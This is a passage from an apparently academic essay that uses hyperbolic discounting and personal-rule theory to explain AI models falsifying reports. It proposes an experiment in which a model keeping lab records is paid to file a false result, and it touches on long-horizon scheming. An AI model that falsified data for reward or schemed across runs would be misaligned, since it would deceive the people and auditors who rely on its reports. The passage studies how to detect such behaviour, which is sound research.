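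It must also care about that news. For a run that values only the outcome of its own conversation, G is zero. Even if it cares about all of them, bundling helps only when the other choices are further in the future. Suppose ten other runs also face the choice now between 50 immediately and 100 in ten days. With k at 0.2, SS leads by 16.7 in each, so treating all eleven as one choice gives SS a lead of 183. If the other choices come in later months, LL leads in each of them, and the sums work as they did for the woman with the monthly pairs. A model without memory could therefore have reason to follow a personal rule, but only if it valued rewards in later conversations that it would never connect with this one.

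It isn't obvious that we should hope for that. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that a shortsighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons. A run that gave weight to the model's later conversations could be honest or deceptive for their sake.

If the same models falsify data in only one of the two cases, the journal or the grant, then a model's conduct in one run isn't a safe basis for predicting much about runs with different prompts. Choices might count as precedents for each other only when their prompts are worded very similarly.

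Some of these difficulties disappear if a record of the model's choices survives. A developer might give the model a file of notes, train later versions on its transcripts, or restrict it after reading them. The present choice then affects later ones, much like the donut in Brown's model. Within a single long conversation, the earlier text acts as a memory, so a model that refused to falsify one report could treat the refusal as a precedent for the next.

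Developers can also give a model a rule without any bargaining. Li and colleagues recommend training models to treat ethical and legal requirements as limits on which plans they consider, not as drawbacks to weigh against the reward. This is closer to Holton's idea of not reconsidering a resolution than to Ainslie's idea of staking future rewards on the present choice. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved as though it had such limits, but a strong enough aversion to breaking rules would have produced the same behavior. It was also tested in only 40 workplaces, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 9 percent.

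### A test that would decide

An experimenter could adapt the test with the stopping option by giving the model a reason to lie. Suppose a model keeps a laboratory's records and must report the results at a known step. A false report that reaches the target earns 50 points when the model files it. A true report earns 100 points, but only after an audit 50 steps later. The model receives all of this, including the results, at the start.

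By the crossing formula, a model that discounts hyperbolically should switch to the false report when 50 − 1/k steps remain before filing, which is 40 steps if k is 0.1 per step. If k is below 0.02, the model should never switch. Whatever its k, it should plan to tell the truth while more than 50 steps remain, so a model that already plans to lie 100 steps ahead is not showing the drinker's pattern.

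The experimenter would ask the model for its plan 100, 60, 30 and 10 steps before the report is due, then let it choose. In control runs, as in the test with the stopping option, the filing date would stay 100 steps away. After each report, a new one with the same payoffs would come due 100 steps later. If the model's preferences reverse, it should again plan to tell the truth and again lie when the new report is due.

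Separate runs would change the size of the payoff, the model's role and the wording, one at a time.

| Explanation | Payoff closer, same size | Payoff larger, same distance | Early plan to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reversal | More deception | More deception | Sincere at a distance, then dropped |
| Larger incentive | No change | More deception | Kept if the payoff stays the same |
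| Different role | No change in the same role | Little change in the same role | Kept in the same role |
| Trained habit | No change | No change unless it resembles a cue from training | May not match the choice |
| Statements that don't govern action | No change | No change | Dropped equally often at every distance |

More than one explanation could be true, so the experimenter would need many runs of each version, with enough randomness in the model's responses to measure how often it lies. Before the main test, the model should choose 100 points over 50 when both are immediate, and correctly answer questions about when each payment arrives. If a model ignores dates, as many did in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' deadline test, the experimenter can't tell whether a reward's nearness affects its choices.

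At 100 steps, the experimenter could offer to send the raw results straight to the auditor in exchange for 5 points, which would make a false report impossible. A model that predicts its own reversal should accept, while one that predicts it will stay honest should keep the points. Since training may have taught the model to accept audits, the experimenter should also make the offer in some runs where there is nothing to falsify, much like Ainslie's check on his pigeons.

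To test for a personal rule, the experimenter could tell some models that this choice is the best indication of how they will choose in every later report, and give the others only a reminder to be honest. The reminder is a necessary control because Ren and colleagues found that a simple instruction to be honest raised honesty by 12.2 percentage points in one small model and 8.8 in another. If the precedent matters, the first message should raise honesty more than the reminder does, and the difference should be larger when the payoff is near. The experimenter should also ask the model how likely it is to report truthfully next time if it does so now, and how likely if it doesn't.

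If the later reports came in the same conversation, an effect might be mere repetition, which is why Abels and colleagues include a tendency to repeat the last action in their model of play. An effect on reports in separate conversations would be much more surprising. It would mean that the model's choice in one run depended partly on what that choice revealed about other runs, even though it could not influence them.

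Researchers could also try to make a model more patient just before it files the report, using the pattern of internal activity that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used to favor long-term answers. If the model's lying resembles the drinker's reversal, the model should then lie less when the payoff is near, with little change when it is far off. The same activity pattern also shifted the model's ordinary writing from dealing with emergencies toward strategy, so it might reduce lying for reasons other than patience. The experimenter would therefore have to test it on reports where lying and honesty pay off at the same moment. If it reduced lying there too, patience would not be the explanation.
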